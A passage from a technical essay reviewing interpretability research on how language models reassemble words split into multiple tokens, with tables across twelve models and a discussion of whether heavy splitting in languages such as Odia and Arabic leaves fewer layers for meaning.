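When the last token was the same, copying the Layer 1 attention output raised the average similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful runs. This closed 53 percent of the gap, more than copying any other single component did. Copying anything from before Layer 1 had no effect, because no information from the first token had yet reached the second position.

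Two controls suggest that this is detokenization. In the first, an attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8 percent of the gap. In the second, Busigin and Pinter tested ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", where there is no word to rebuild. On a slightly different measure that works for both cases, the copy closed 6.2 percent of the gap for ordinary words and 50.8 percent for split ones. The copy also raised agreement with the whole word's most probable next token from 3.5 to 27.6 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for successful splits.

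When the first token was the same, copying the Layer 1 attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap. The attention outputs in these pairs were already almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Copying the Layer 1 MLP output closed 53 percent. So the attention output in Layer 1 depends mainly on the first token, and the MLP plays a large part in combining that information with the last token to produce the right word.

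### What attention sends and what the MLP does with it

Most of the attention effect comes from three heads in Layer 1. Head 27 alone closes 17 percent of the gap, heads 24 and 28 together close 7 percent, and all three together close 39 percent. The effect depends almost entirely on the values they read from the first token. Their output is only weakly similar to the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention moves the vector slightly in the right direction and the MLP completes the word's representation.

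Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as retrieving the word from a stored lexicon, while Busigin and Pinter argue that it combines the pieces in a continuous way. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP by different factors, and canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 with no output to 0.95 at normal strength, then declined. They take the lack of any sudden jump as evidence against retrieval. But they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it, so the final vector could change smoothly even if the MLP had looked the word up in a table. The experiment therefore doesn't settle the question, and scaling the input would be a better test.

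The two studies also seem to disagree about which MLPs matter. Busigin and Pinter found that removing the MLP output of any single layer after Layer 3 made almost no difference, while Kaplan and colleagues found that removing every output that matched the word did serious damage. Both results are possible if several layers add the same information, because the remaining layers can make up for the loss of one.

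### Words of three to six pieces

For longer words, Busigin and Pinter split single-token words into as many as six pieces, such as "anticipation" into "ant", "ic", "ipa" and "tion". They paired splits that differed only in the first piece, the one furthest from the end. They copied the whole vector at the last position, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80 percent of the gap. From that layer on, the last position depends little on further information from the first piece.

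In Llama-2 7B, this happened at Layer 2 for two-piece words and at Layer 6 for six-piece words. The third piece added about three layers, and each later piece added less than one. Kaplan and colleagues could read out words in the same model only at layers much later than Layer 2. Patching detects when the necessary information has arrived, but the model may still need several layers to turn it into a recognisable word.

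Extra pieces hinder the model so little because the middle ones help pass information along. To test this, Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at the middle positions in successful runs with those from the paired failed runs. The tokens at these positions were the same in both runs, so the replacement could do harm only by changing the information those positions had already received from the first piece. In five-piece words, each middle position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each position further right.

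Replacing all the middle positions at once reduced canonicity by up to 9 percent in three-piece words and 21 percent in five-piece words. In five-piece words, this drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing the positions one at a time, so when one position is replaced, the others can partly make up for it. Even with all of them replaced, most of the canonicity remained, so much of the information must also reach the last piece directly.

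A piece's distance from the last position matters, as does the number of pieces. When two three-piece splits differed in the middle piece rather than the first, the necessary information reached the last position by Layer 3 instead of Layer 5.

### Why the depth differs between models

The two steps occurred in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but at very different depths. The table gives the first layer at which the patch closed 80 percent of the gap.

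| Model | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces | Layers in model | Position encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 28 | Rotary |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 26 | Rotary |
| Llama-2 7B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 32 | Rotary |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 | Rotary |
| Pythia 410M | 3 | 5 | 6 | 24 | Rotary |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 32 | Rotary |
| BLOOM 7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 30 | ALiBi |
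| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 5 | 8 | 11 | 24 | Learned |
| OPT 1.3B | 7 | 10 | 11 | 24 | Learned |
| GPT-2 Large | 7 | 13 | 15 | 36 | Learned |
| GPT-2 XL | 7 | 14 | 17 | 48 | Learned |
| OPT 6.7B | 10 | 13 | 14 | 32 | Learned |

The layers a model needs to rebuild a word vary most clearly with its position encoding, the method it uses to represent the order of its tokens. Models with learned encoding, such as GPT-2, add a stored vector for each position. Rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so attention scores depend directly on the distance between tokens. The paper gives a range of 1 to 5 layers for rotary models and 5 to 10 for those with learned encoding. In the table, two-piece words need Layers 1 to 3 with rotary encoding and Layers 5 to 10 with learned encoding.

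Twelve models is a small sample, and the models also differ in other ways. The closest comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share training data and a tokenizer. GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, needs only Layer 1 to rebuild a word from two pieces, while GPT-Neo needs Layer 5, but GPT-J is also more than four times as large. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the three Pythia models range from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and need exactly the same layers. The 16-layer Pythia therefore uses a larger share of its depth than the 32-layer one, which matters for any argument about a layer budget.

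Busigin and Pinter suggest that a rotary model can attend precisely to the previous token in a single step, while a model with learned positions must first identify that token, but they haven't tested this explanation. Kamoda and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 already favours nearby partner tokens in its first layer, yet in GPT-2 Large and XL, copying the vector after Layer 1 closes only 2.3 percent of the gap. The models differ in size, but the contrast suggests that attending to the right token is only a small part of rebuilding a word.

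The rule that each later piece adds less than one layer doesn't hold for every model either. The fourth piece adds three layers in GPT-J and seven in BLOOM, so a four-piece word needs 17 of BLOOM's 30 layers. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, and Busigin and Pinter attribute the slow process to less precise position information. But BLOOM is the only one of the twelve models tested that uses ALiBi and the only one built for many languages, so the extra layers could come from the position encoding, the multilingual training or something else. There is also reason for some caution about BLOOM's data, because the paper lists exactly 8,933 single-token words for both BLOOM and Llama-2, although the two have different tokenizers.

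### Early signs of failure

If a model rebuilds a split word mostly in its early layers, it should be possible to tell from those layers whether it has succeeded. Busigin and Pinter took the top and bottom fifths of split words by canonicity, averaged the early vectors of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and a new word's position along it predicts whether the model will succeed in rebuilding that word.

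At Layer 2 of Llama-2 7B, this separated the two groups with a score of 0.94 for words in isolation and 0.97 for words in sentences, where 0.5 is chance. A direction calculated from isolated words still scored 0.91 on new words in sentences. The test leaves out the middle 60 percent of words, which are the hardest to classify, so accuracy on all words would be lower. In the other models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 in isolation and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences.

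### Parts of words come first

Models can also form parts of a word before the whole, which Mehta and colleagues call subword detokenization. They applied Patchscopes at every piece of a word, not only the last, and checked whether the model could repeat the word up to and including that piece. In their example, the tokenizer cuts the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The vector at "ay" gave "Lay" in the first layer, and the vector at "la" gave "Layla" in the fifth. They also saw beginnings form before whole words in languages ranging from English to Gujarati.

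This fits well with the finding that middle positions pass information along in Llama-2. But Patchscopes shows only that a vector contains some information, so it doesn't prove that the model uses "Lay" to build "Layla". The replacement experiments, by contrast, show that Llama-2 depends on the middle positions.

Mehta and colleagues wanted to use these partly built words to represent text with fewer tokens in languages whose words are heavily split. Their method, FragMend, gives each readable word or part of a word its own token and derives that token's embedding from the vector at which the word or part became readable. They tested it on 14 languages, half of them in non-Latin scripts, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because FragMend adds parts as well as whole words, it found two to three times as many new tokens as the whole-word method of Kaplan and colleagues.

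How well the model can use these tokens is a better test than whether it can repeat them. In several non-Latin-script languages, embeddings from the model's own rebuilt vectors scored about 20 points higher than simpler methods, such as averaging the pieces' embeddings, so the vectors must contain information about the word that the average does not. Averaging worked best for languages in Latin script, though. The rebuilt vectors also did badly in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, which suggests that training data is one limit on detokenization, separate from the number of pieces.

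The rebuilt vectors were not complete replacements for the original tokens either. The table shows accuracy on a reading comprehension test.

| | Original tokens | Whole words added | Words and parts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 80.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 |
| Gujarati | 79.6 | 75.0 | 68.9 |
| Odia | 81.9 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Burmese | 76.0 | 72.8 | 61.6 |

Sorting sentences by topic was easier, with Gujarati scoring 82.8 with the original tokens and 83.9 with words and parts added. The new tokens probably preserve enough information to identify the general subject but lose some detail. Some of the loss may come from converting the vectors into embeddings, or from the short training that followed, so the loss doesn't directly measure how well Qwen3 rebuilds words.

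For at least a third of the candidate words in low-resource languages, the model never managed to repeat the word. Mehta and colleagues report success rates for each language, but not the layers at which its words become readable. Their results therefore show that detokenization occurs in languages whose words are heavily split, but not whether it takes longer there.

### Larger models recover more

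Mehta and colleagues tested four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and found that the larger ones generally recovered more words and word parts in Amharic, Gujarati, Odia and Burmese. They suggest that smaller models recover fewer because languages compete for space in them and because they have fewer layers at which a word can become readable. The second reason is partly an effect of the method, because a word counts as recovered if Patchscopes succeeds at any layer, which gives deeper models more attempts.

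The 4-billion-parameter model saved fewer tokens than the trend would predict. When the researchers read its outputs, they found that it often produced reasoning or extra instructions instead of repeating the word. This happened at some layer for nearly half of the Gujarati words they sampled and 30 percent of the Odia words, but for none in the 2-billion-parameter model. The sample was small, at 40 words per language, but it shows that a model can fail the repetition test for reasons unrelated to detokenization. Llama-2 may likewise have rebuilt some of the 22.6 percent of English words it never repeated, but in a form that Patchscopes couldn't reveal.

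### From English to Burmese and Odia

Canonicity compares a split word with its single-token version, so Busigin and Pinter could study only English words that have one. They note that this excludes the words for which detokenization probably matters most, such as rare words, technical terms and names. Canonicity would also count a vector as a partial failure if it differed from the single-token version, even though it might work perfectly well in later layers.

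The claim that Burmese and Odia words go through the same two steps at similar depths is therefore an inference. It is plausible because both steps occur in all twelve models and because Mehta and colleagues found partly built words in other scripts. But there are reasons to expect differences in both directions. For example, a naturally split word appears in the same pieces throughout training, so the model may rebuild it more easily than an English word that researchers split for an experiment.

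However, Qwen3 uses almost ten times as many tokens for Odia as for English, so many Odia words probably have more than the six pieces that Busigin and Pinter tested. Some of those pieces may also be incomplete characters, which the English splits did not include. To measure the depth at which the model rebuilds such words, researchers would need either a different comparison vector or a test based on what the model does with the word.

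## Does rebuilding words leave fewer layers for meaning?

If a model needs more layers to rebuild an Odia word than an English one, it may have fewer layers left to work out what the word means. Harrasse and colleagues make this layer-budget argument most directly. They trained the tokenizer for their 12-layer models on equal amounts of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text, but it still cut many Arabic words into small fragments. From graphs of the models' features, they conclude that the layers up to Layer 3 had to rebuild Arabic words "rather than learning higher-level meaning". They don't report how many layers an unsplit Arabic word needs, so we can't tell how many of these layers were needed because of splitting.

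*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) suggests that a language with more tokens per word needs "deeper aggregation" before a word's meaning is available. *SuTRA* (2026), which proposes a tokenizer that takes account of word roots, describes the problem as lost capacity instead. Capacity differs from depth because each layer has a limited number of neurons and attention heads, and a model could run short of these while it still had plenty of layers. Widening the model would fix that shortage but not a shortage of layers.

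### The argument as a sum

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model has a fixed number of layers.
2. The more tokens a word has, the more layers the model needs to rebuild it.
3. The model can't activate a word's concept features until it has rebuilt the word.
4. The model needs its last layers to turn concepts into tokens of the output language.
5. Therefore, the more heavily the tokenizer splits a language, the fewer layers the model has for shared concepts in that language.

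As a sum of depths:

*C*(*n*) = *L* − *A*(*n*) − *O*

*L* is the number of layers in the model, *A*(*n*) is the number needed to rebuild a word of *n* tokens, *O* is the number needed for output, and *C*(*n*) is the number left for concepts. The formula is an idealisation because it assumes that each layer does only one of these three jobs and that the jobs happen in sequence. If they overlap, splitting a word takes fewer layers away from concepts than the formula implies.

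Splitting a word into six tokens instead of two loses *C*(2) − *C*(6) layers. This equals *A*(6) − *A*(2), because *L* and *O* cancel out. The number of lost layers therefore depends only on the delay in rebuilding the word, but how much the loss matters depends on how many layers the model has.

### What a delay of four layers costs

Busigin and Pinter found that in Llama-2 7B, the necessary information reaches the last token by Layer 2 for two-token words and by Layer 6 for six-token words. The six-token words take four more layers, or 12.5 percent of the model's 32. This figure holds only if rebuilding ends at their threshold, the layer at which a patch closes 80 percent of the gap, and if English words split for an experiment behave like words that the tokenizer always splits.

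The same four layers would be a third of a 12-layer model, assuming the delay is a fixed number of layers and not a fixed share of the model's depth. The three Pythia models support this assumption, since they have 16, 24 and 32 layers but rebuild words at the same layers. However, none of the twelve models in the study has as few as 12 layers. If the delay shrank in proportion to depth, it would be only 1.5 layers in a 12-layer model.

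The loss is larger as a share of the layers available for concepts than as a share of all layers. Suppose a model uses the last eighth of its layers for output, as in the 80-layer Llama-2 that Wendler and colleagues studied. Layer numbers start at 0, so a word rebuilt at Layer 2 has used three layers. In a 32-layer model, going from two-token to six-token words would cut the layers left for concepts from 25 to 21, or by 16 percent. In a 12-layer model, it would cut them from 7.5 to 3.5, or by more than half.

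Other models have different delays. The table compares four-token words with two-token words, using the layers that Busigin and Pinter report.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Extra layers for four tokens | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 9% |
| Pythia 1B | Rotary | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 4 | 13% |
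| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 10 | 21% |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 12 | 40% |

The two additional tokens used up three or four layers in the six rotary models and between four and ten in the five models with learned positions. A single figure for how many layers splitting uses up would therefore be misleading, even for English.

### The cost of each further token

In every model in the study, words split into more tokens take more layers to rebuild, but the delay does not grow steadily. In Llama-2 7B, the third token accounts for three of the four layers of delay. If this pattern held for longer words, a ten-token word would need only one or two more layers than a six-token word.

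The pattern may not extend to languages such as Odia. BLOOM doesn't follow it even in English, and an experiment in *SuTRA* suggests that the kind of piece also matters. The experiment used Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each item from the items that appear near it, to get vectors for whole words and their pieces. Small networks then predicted each word's vector from the average of its pieces' vectors.

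For Hindi, *SuTRA*'s pieces explained 45 percent of the variation in the word vectors with a linear network and 50 percent with a nonlinear one. BPE's pieces explained 33 and 34 percent. In Marathi and Gujarati, the two tokenizers were almost equal with a linear network, but *SuTRA* was ahead by 5 to 7 points with a nonlinear one. The nonlinear network hardly improved the result for BPE's Hindi pieces, so some splits may be hard to put back together however many layers a model has. However, averaging the pieces discards their order, which a transformer keeps, and the experiment doesn't measure layers. It matters to the budget because *A* probably depends on which tokens a word has as well as how many.

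### Starting on the meaning early

The weakest of the four premises is that a model must finish rebuilding a word before it can start processing the word's meaning. Every layer adds to the same vector, and different heads and neurons in one layer can do different work, so a model can do both at once.

Harrasse and colleagues found that some work on meaning begins in the first layer. When the tokenizer kept words whole, the first attention and MLP blocks already linked words with the same meaning in different languages. In one of their models, Arabic features also connected "qalb" (heart) with an older sense of the word, "change" or "transformation". A defender of the layer budget can reply that the model didn't need to rebuild these words. If the model processes the meaning of unsplit words from Layer 0, split words lose that early start, although the loss may be smaller than the formula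 suggests.

Part of a word can also give a clue to its meaning. A model that has formed "Lay" by the first layer has some information about "Layla" before the name is complete. But this helps only if the beginning is related to the whole word, and in heavily split words it often isn't. For example, a few bytes of an Odia letter reveal very little beyond the script.

Context is a better source of early information. After "She ordered a cup of", a drink is likely before the model has read any part of the next word. The model could activate features for drinks from the context alone and use the word's pieces only to determine which drink.

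Busigin and Pinter's experiments suggest that context helps mostly after the word is rebuilt. At the layer where rebuilding is largely complete, the direction that predicts failed splits in isolated words worked almost as well on words in sentences, with a score difference of at most 0.04 across all twelve models and a median of 0.004. It worked much less well in deeper layers, because the vector at the last token had taken in more of the sentence. Context could still supply a concept in the middle layers, but it doesn't seem to replace the early rebuilding. In a heavily split language, the surrounding words have to be rebuilt too, so context may also arrive late.

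A delay could also be harmless if the model has more layers than it needs. Qian and Scherrer found that in three models, the content of a prompt begins to affect the output between 44 and 59 percent of the way through the layers. In a 32-layer model, that would be no earlier than about Layer 14, well after Llama-2 7B has rebuilt a six-token word by Layer 6. However, the model may need the layers in between to choose between several senses of a word or to relate the word to the rest of the sentence, and a delay would postpone that work as well.

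Shallow models have less room for a delay. In the 12-layer model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without English, features were most multilingual at Layers 5 and 6. If Arabic words take until Layer 3 there too, they are rebuilt just before this peak. Rebuilding that lasted until Layer 6 would overlap with it. Depth alone doesn't guarantee spare layers, since BLOOM has 30 layers but takes until Layer 17 to rebuild a four-token English word.

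### The last layers

There is fairly strong evidence that models use their last layers for language-specific output, but the formula uses the same *O* for every language. Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on Arabic, Chinese and German, then compared its features before and after. Most of the change was in the late layers, where fine-tuning strengthened features for the target language. Word rebuilding in the early layers also increased.

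This suggests that weak output features were a large part of the problem in these languages. If producing Arabic takes more layers than producing English, Arabic would have fewer layers for concepts even if rebuilding words took no more layers than in English. But late features could also be weak because they receive poor information from earlier layers, so the location of the changes doesn't show where the problem began.

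### Extra tokens as extra computation

A word with more tokens also gets more computation, because every layer processes every token. A 32-layer model does 64 layer computations for a two-token word and 192 for a six-token word. *ByT5* (2021), which introduced a model that reads bytes, notes that its sequences are about four times as long for the same text and that the extra computation may be an advantage.

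In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether this additional computation is useful. Their byte-level transformers consistently outperformed subword transformers as model size increased. The byte models also had special embeddings and a special training method, so we can't attribute the improvement to longer sequences alone. But the result does show that splitting text into many small units doesn't have to make a model worse.

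The extra positions created by splitting a word into more tokens are not a substitute for more layers. Theoretical work on pause tokens, which are meaningless symbols such as "..." that researchers add to an input, explains why. London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that these symbols let a transformer compute more functions. In their construction, the added positions act as the gates and wires of a logic circuit, and two transformer layers carry out one layer of the circuit. More positions allow more gates to work in parallel, but the number of sequential steps still depends on the number of layers.

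They also proved that for any number of layers, a model with some larger number of layers can compute something the smaller model can't, even if both have a very large supply of pause tokens. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a fixed-depth transformer with padding can solve exactly the problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve with gates that count their active inputs. To solve problems beyond these, the study runs the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that depth and numerical precision are the main limits on padded transformers.

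These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights as inputs become very long. They don't show that rebuilding an ordinary word requires more sequential steps than a trained model has. Some evidence also suggests that models have to learn to use additional positions. London and Kanade cite Goyal and colleagues, whose model performed better on reasoning and mathematics after training with pause tokens, and Lanham and colleagues, who found that performance fell when they replaced a model's written reasoning with dots at test time. Models do see split words throughout training, so they could learn to use the extra positions.

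The tokens within a word are less useful for extra computation than pause tokens at the end of an input. A pause token can attend to the whole input before it, but the first five tokens of a six-token word can't attend to the sixth. At those five positions, the model can only process parts of the word for later tokens to use.

By contrast, tokens that the model writes itself add steps in sequence, because each one enters at the first layer and can carry a result from the end of the previous pass. A model that first restated an Odia question in English could then work on words that are mostly single tokens. The number of layers therefore limits what a model can do in each pass rather than in a long answer as a whole. But the model must understand the question well enough to restate it, and the limit still applies to that first reading.

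### Words the model never rebuilds

The formula wrongly assumes that the model eventually rebuilds every word. Busigin and Pinter split "gender" into two tokens in two ways. With "g" and "ender", the vector near the end of Llama-2 7B was almost the same as the whole word's (similarity 0.98), but with "ge" and "nder" the similarity was only 0.36.

Such failures seem to be largely determined in the early layers, since the vectors at Layer 2 already predict quite accurately which words will fail. A limited layer budget could also cause failures if rebuilding a word took so long that the model ran out of layers. That is unlikely for "ge" and "nder", because the word has only two tokens and the similarity is still low at Layer 30. More layers would probably not help once the model has processed the last token as the start of another word.

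Mehta and colleagues count a word as rebuilt if the model can repeat it from a vector at any layer, so even a word rebuilt in a late layer passes their test. Some words may fail because of the test itself, but if the model never rebuilds many words in a heavily split language, its concept features for that language could be weak even if the model is very deep. The number of available layers would then explain only part of the problem.

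### Late, weak or missing concepts

Heavy splitting could affect a concept feature in three ways. The feature could become active at a later layer but still reach its usual strength, become active at the usual layer but remain weaker, or, for some words, never become active. The layer-budget explanation directly predicts only the delay, although a delay can also reduce the feature's strength if the output phase begins before the feature has fully developed.

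| | Later | Weaker | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer profile | Rises later, then reaches the usual level | Rises at the usual layer but stays lower | Stays low at every layer |
| Deeper model of the same design | Same delay in layers, but a smaller share of depth | Little change from depth alone | Little change from depth alone |
| Position encoding that slows rebuilding | Longer delay | No consistent change | No consistent change |

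Averaging over many words can make these effects hard to tell apart. If a model activates the right feature for two-thirds of the words in a language but not for the rest, the average looks as if the feature were weaker for every word. Researchers would need results for each word to see the difference. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence causes a similar problem, because a heavily split language contributes more incomplete pieces. The average could then look weak even if the vector at the last token of every word represents that word well.

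In a shallow model, a delayed feature can also look weak, because the output phase begins before the feature reaches full strength. Adding layers while keeping the model's width and training data the same would test this. If the feature then reaches full strength, the cause was a shortage of layers. If a wider model of the same depth does better instead, the capacity version of the argument is more plausible.

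Past experiments with depth used models that read single characters, an extreme form of splitting. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (2018) reports that its character model improved when depth increased from 12 to 64 layers. This improvement would be expected if rebuilding words uses up layers, but many kinds of model improve with depth, so the result needs a comparison with a subword model.

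*Character-level NMT and language similarity* (2023) compared character and subword models of different depths on translation from Czech. A character model with 16 encoder layers scored 0.32 for translation into German on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, while equally deep subword models scored 0.19 and 0.16. A shallower subword model scored higher than all three, with 0.36. Extra depth often made the subword models much worse, while the character models stayed about the same or got slightly worse, rather than improving as the layer budget idea predicts.

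Measurements across layers have given clearer signs of a delay. Guo and colleagues used brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French, and tested which layer of a language model best predicted the brain activity. The best layer was an estimated 1.8 layers later for Chinese than for English. Adjusting for tokens per word reduced the difference to 0.7 layers, so tokenization could account for about 60 percent of the delay. They treat this figure as an upper limit because Chinese words also differ in how much information they carry. The estimate is very uncertain because the study covered only three languages, each recorded at a different site.

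von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, changed only the tokenizer and also found a pattern that looks like a delay, since English and German became closely aligned three layers earlier with the best tokenizer than with the worst, but were well aligned in the later layers with both. Cross-lingual transfer hardly changed, so even a real delay may do little harm to what one language gains from another.

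Churchill and Skiena found some evidence that the effect of splitting can disappear by the last layer. They gave Llama 3.2 1B new tokens for characters that its tokenizer had split into several tokens, in 12 low-resource languages. The vectors after the last layer were often similar with and without the new tokens. If splitting characters did lasting damage, removing the splits should have changed these vectors more. But the new tokens covered characters, not whole words, and two similar vectors could both represent the text poorly.

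## Do concepts form later in heavily split languages?

Measurements on trained models show that heavily split languages tend to share weaker features with English. There is much less evidence that concepts form in later layers for these languages. Few studies compare languages layer by layer, and the effect of splitting is hard to separate from those of training data, script and word structure.

### Five languages in a 12-layer model

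Harrasse and colleagues ran the most detailed study. Their 12-layer models have about 178 million parameters, use the GPT-2 design, and were trained on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally, so Arabic's share ranged from 20 to 2.5 percent. All the models used the same balanced tokenizer, with 119,547 entries.

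To find features, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on a balanced sample of the five languages. To measure how multilingual a feature is, they took the 100 short pieces of text on which it was most active and calculated the proportion *p* that came from each language:

score = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*₅ ln *p*₅) ÷ ln 5

The score is 0 if all the texts are in one language and 1 if they are spread evenly over all five. The table gives scores for four invented features.

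| Feature | English | German | French | Chinese | Arabic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| No Arabic | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Mostly Arabic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 80 | 0.48 |
| Only Arabic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.00 |

For the feature with no Arabic, *p* is 0.25 in each of the other four languages, so each language's term is 0.25 × ln 0.25 = −0.347. The four terms add up to −1.386, and dividing 1.386 by ln 5 (1.609) gives 0.86.

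The researchers averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often. The average rose and then fell across the layers in all four language mixes. The early scores are low partly because most features in Layer 0, and to a lesser extent in Layers 1 and 2, respond to a single token, and many tokens occur mainly in one language.

The average also can't show when Arabic begins to share features with the other languages, since a feature that never responds to Arabic can still score 0.86. The graphs for individual prompts are more informative. The researchers translated "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" into all five languages, and each version activated multilingual groups of features in the middle layers. They conclude that Arabic develops the same shared representations as the other languages in Layers 5 and 6, even though its words are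 split into many tokens. This is evidence against a long delay, but it rests on a few prompts, and the researchers grouped the features by hand.

### How Arabic uses the early layers

The evidence for a shorter delay comes from the same graphs, in which the model is still putting Arabic words together up to Layer 3. Arabic words averaged only 29 percent more tokens than English words (1.97 versus 1.53), but Harrasse and colleagues classed 89 percent of the Arabic tokens as meaningless fragments, compared with 58 percent of the English ones. For example, the tokenizer cut "tafaqad" (inspect) into "taf" and "qad", neither of which has a meaning, but cut "reading" into "read" and "ing". If Arabic does need more layers, whether the tokens carry meaning may therefore matter more than how many there are.

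Dividing the vocabulary more fairly would probably not help much. The paper's fertility ratios for language-specific tokenizers range only from 0.96 to 1.06. The researchers take this as evidence that the shared tokenizer treats the five languages fairly and that the extra splitting comes from the structure of Arabic words. But this makes the cause of the delay harder to identify, because that structure could make Arabic harder to learn even without splitting.

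Position encoding is another possible cause. Harrasse and colleagues' models use learned absolute positions, like the slower models that Busigin and Pinter tested. In those slower models, the position of a word's first piece remained essential until Layers 5 to 8, compared with Layers 1 or 2 in rotary models. The two studies' layer numbers aren't directly comparable, because the methods differ and Harrasse and colleagues' models are smaller. But a rotary model might rebuild the same Arabic words sooner, and Harrasse and colleagues' models might also take several layers to rebuild split English words. The work up to Layer 3 may therefore not be specific to Arabic.

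### Weak links and missing features

Harrasse and colleagues also measured how strongly each language's tokens connect to the features needed for a task, such as those that make the model name sports. The connection was weaker in languages whose words were split more (correlation −0.82). With one data point for each of five languages, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time.

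The measure also partly guarantees the result. It compares the vector straight after the embedding step with the direction that activates the feature group. No layer has combined the pieces by then, so a fragment such as "taf" is unlikely to point towards the right concept. The weak connection shows how much processing remains, but not whether the concept is still weak afterwards.

The researchers also tested features in later layers. When they asked for the opposite of "men", the features that link men and women were missing in Arabic in the model trained on 90 percent English. They were present in Arabic in the model trained on 50 percent English, where the Arabic share was 12.5 percent instead of 2.5 percent. Both models used the same tokenizer, so the difference must come from the training text. When the researchers added the missing features to the Arabic run, the model answered correctly,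 which shows that the later layers could use the concept if it was present.

A gap between languages remained even when the model was trained on equal amounts of each. Given "Football, cycling, baseball are all", the balanced model failed only in Arabic, and it succeeded when the researchers strengthened the features for naming sports. They attribute the failure to the splitting of Arabic words. This is better evidence for an effect of tokenization because the amounts of text were equal, but Arabic also differs from the other languages in script and word structure. The researchers also tried many strengths and kept those that worked, so the test doesn't show how weak the features were originally.

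Both failures involve features that are weak or missing, not features that reach full strength a few layers late. A delay in the early layers could have weakened these features, but so could a lack of training text.

Fine-tuning the model on Arabic or German alone made its early layers better at assembling words from their pieces, although the tokenizer hadn't changed. Fine-tuning it on Chinese made them worse. The researchers suggest that the model memorised more of the Chinese text instead of learning general rules, but they didn't test this. The Arabic and German results suggest that a model with enough layers can still fail to rebuild words because it has seen too few examples of them.

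The study uses one tokenizer throughout, as its authors acknowledge, so it can't show what would have happened to the same models' Arabic features if the tokenizer had split Arabic into larger or more meaningful pieces.

### Fertility and similarity to English

Studying more languages lets researchers check whether the more heavily split ones are also less similar to English inside the model. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, compared 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. They studied the "assistant persona", a direction that separates the model's default answers from those it gives when told to play a role, such as a soldier or a shaman. For each language, they averaged the model's activations over the tokens of its answers, then subtracted the role-playing average from the default average.

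At Layer 32, in the middle of the model, the cosine similarity between a language's direction and the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Random variation can't explain the low values, because two separate runs in the same language had a similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili.

Similarity to English had a correlation of −0.875 with fertility, so the more heavily split languages had less similar directions. Its correlation with a language's share of web pages was 0.774. The researchers then put both factors into one regression:

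| | Fertility | Share of web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to English | −0.429 (p = 0.005) | 0.485 (p = 0.002) |
| Length of the direction | not significant (p = 0.544) | 0.758 (p < 0.001) |

Both factors helped predict similarity to English, but only the share of web pages helped predict the length of the direction, which measures how far apart the two kinds of answer are. In a separate regression, similarity to English in basic vocabulary had no significant effect once web share was included. The paper doesn't report a regression with all three factors.

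The study measures fertility in tokens per character so that it can include languages without spaces. This makes Chinese look heavily split because each character carries so much meaning, but in Serval's data Qwen3 uses almost the same number of tokens for Chinese as for English. Chinese also has an unusually low similarity to English, 0.621, so it probably strengthens the correlation for a reason unrelated to over-segmentation. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because Yoo and colleagues got the same result with tokens per word in the 26 languages where they could count words.

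Their comparison across layers is closer to a test for a delay. Similarity to English rose through the middle layers, and the gap between languages with a lot of web text and those with little shrank in later layers, as we would expect from a delay. However, the gap never closed, so a delay can't be the whole explanation. The comparison also groups languages by amount of web text, not by fertility. In addition, a persona is a much broader concept than "small" or "flower", and it may differ between languages because of culture or how the developers trained the model.

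### Telling a sentence from a near copy

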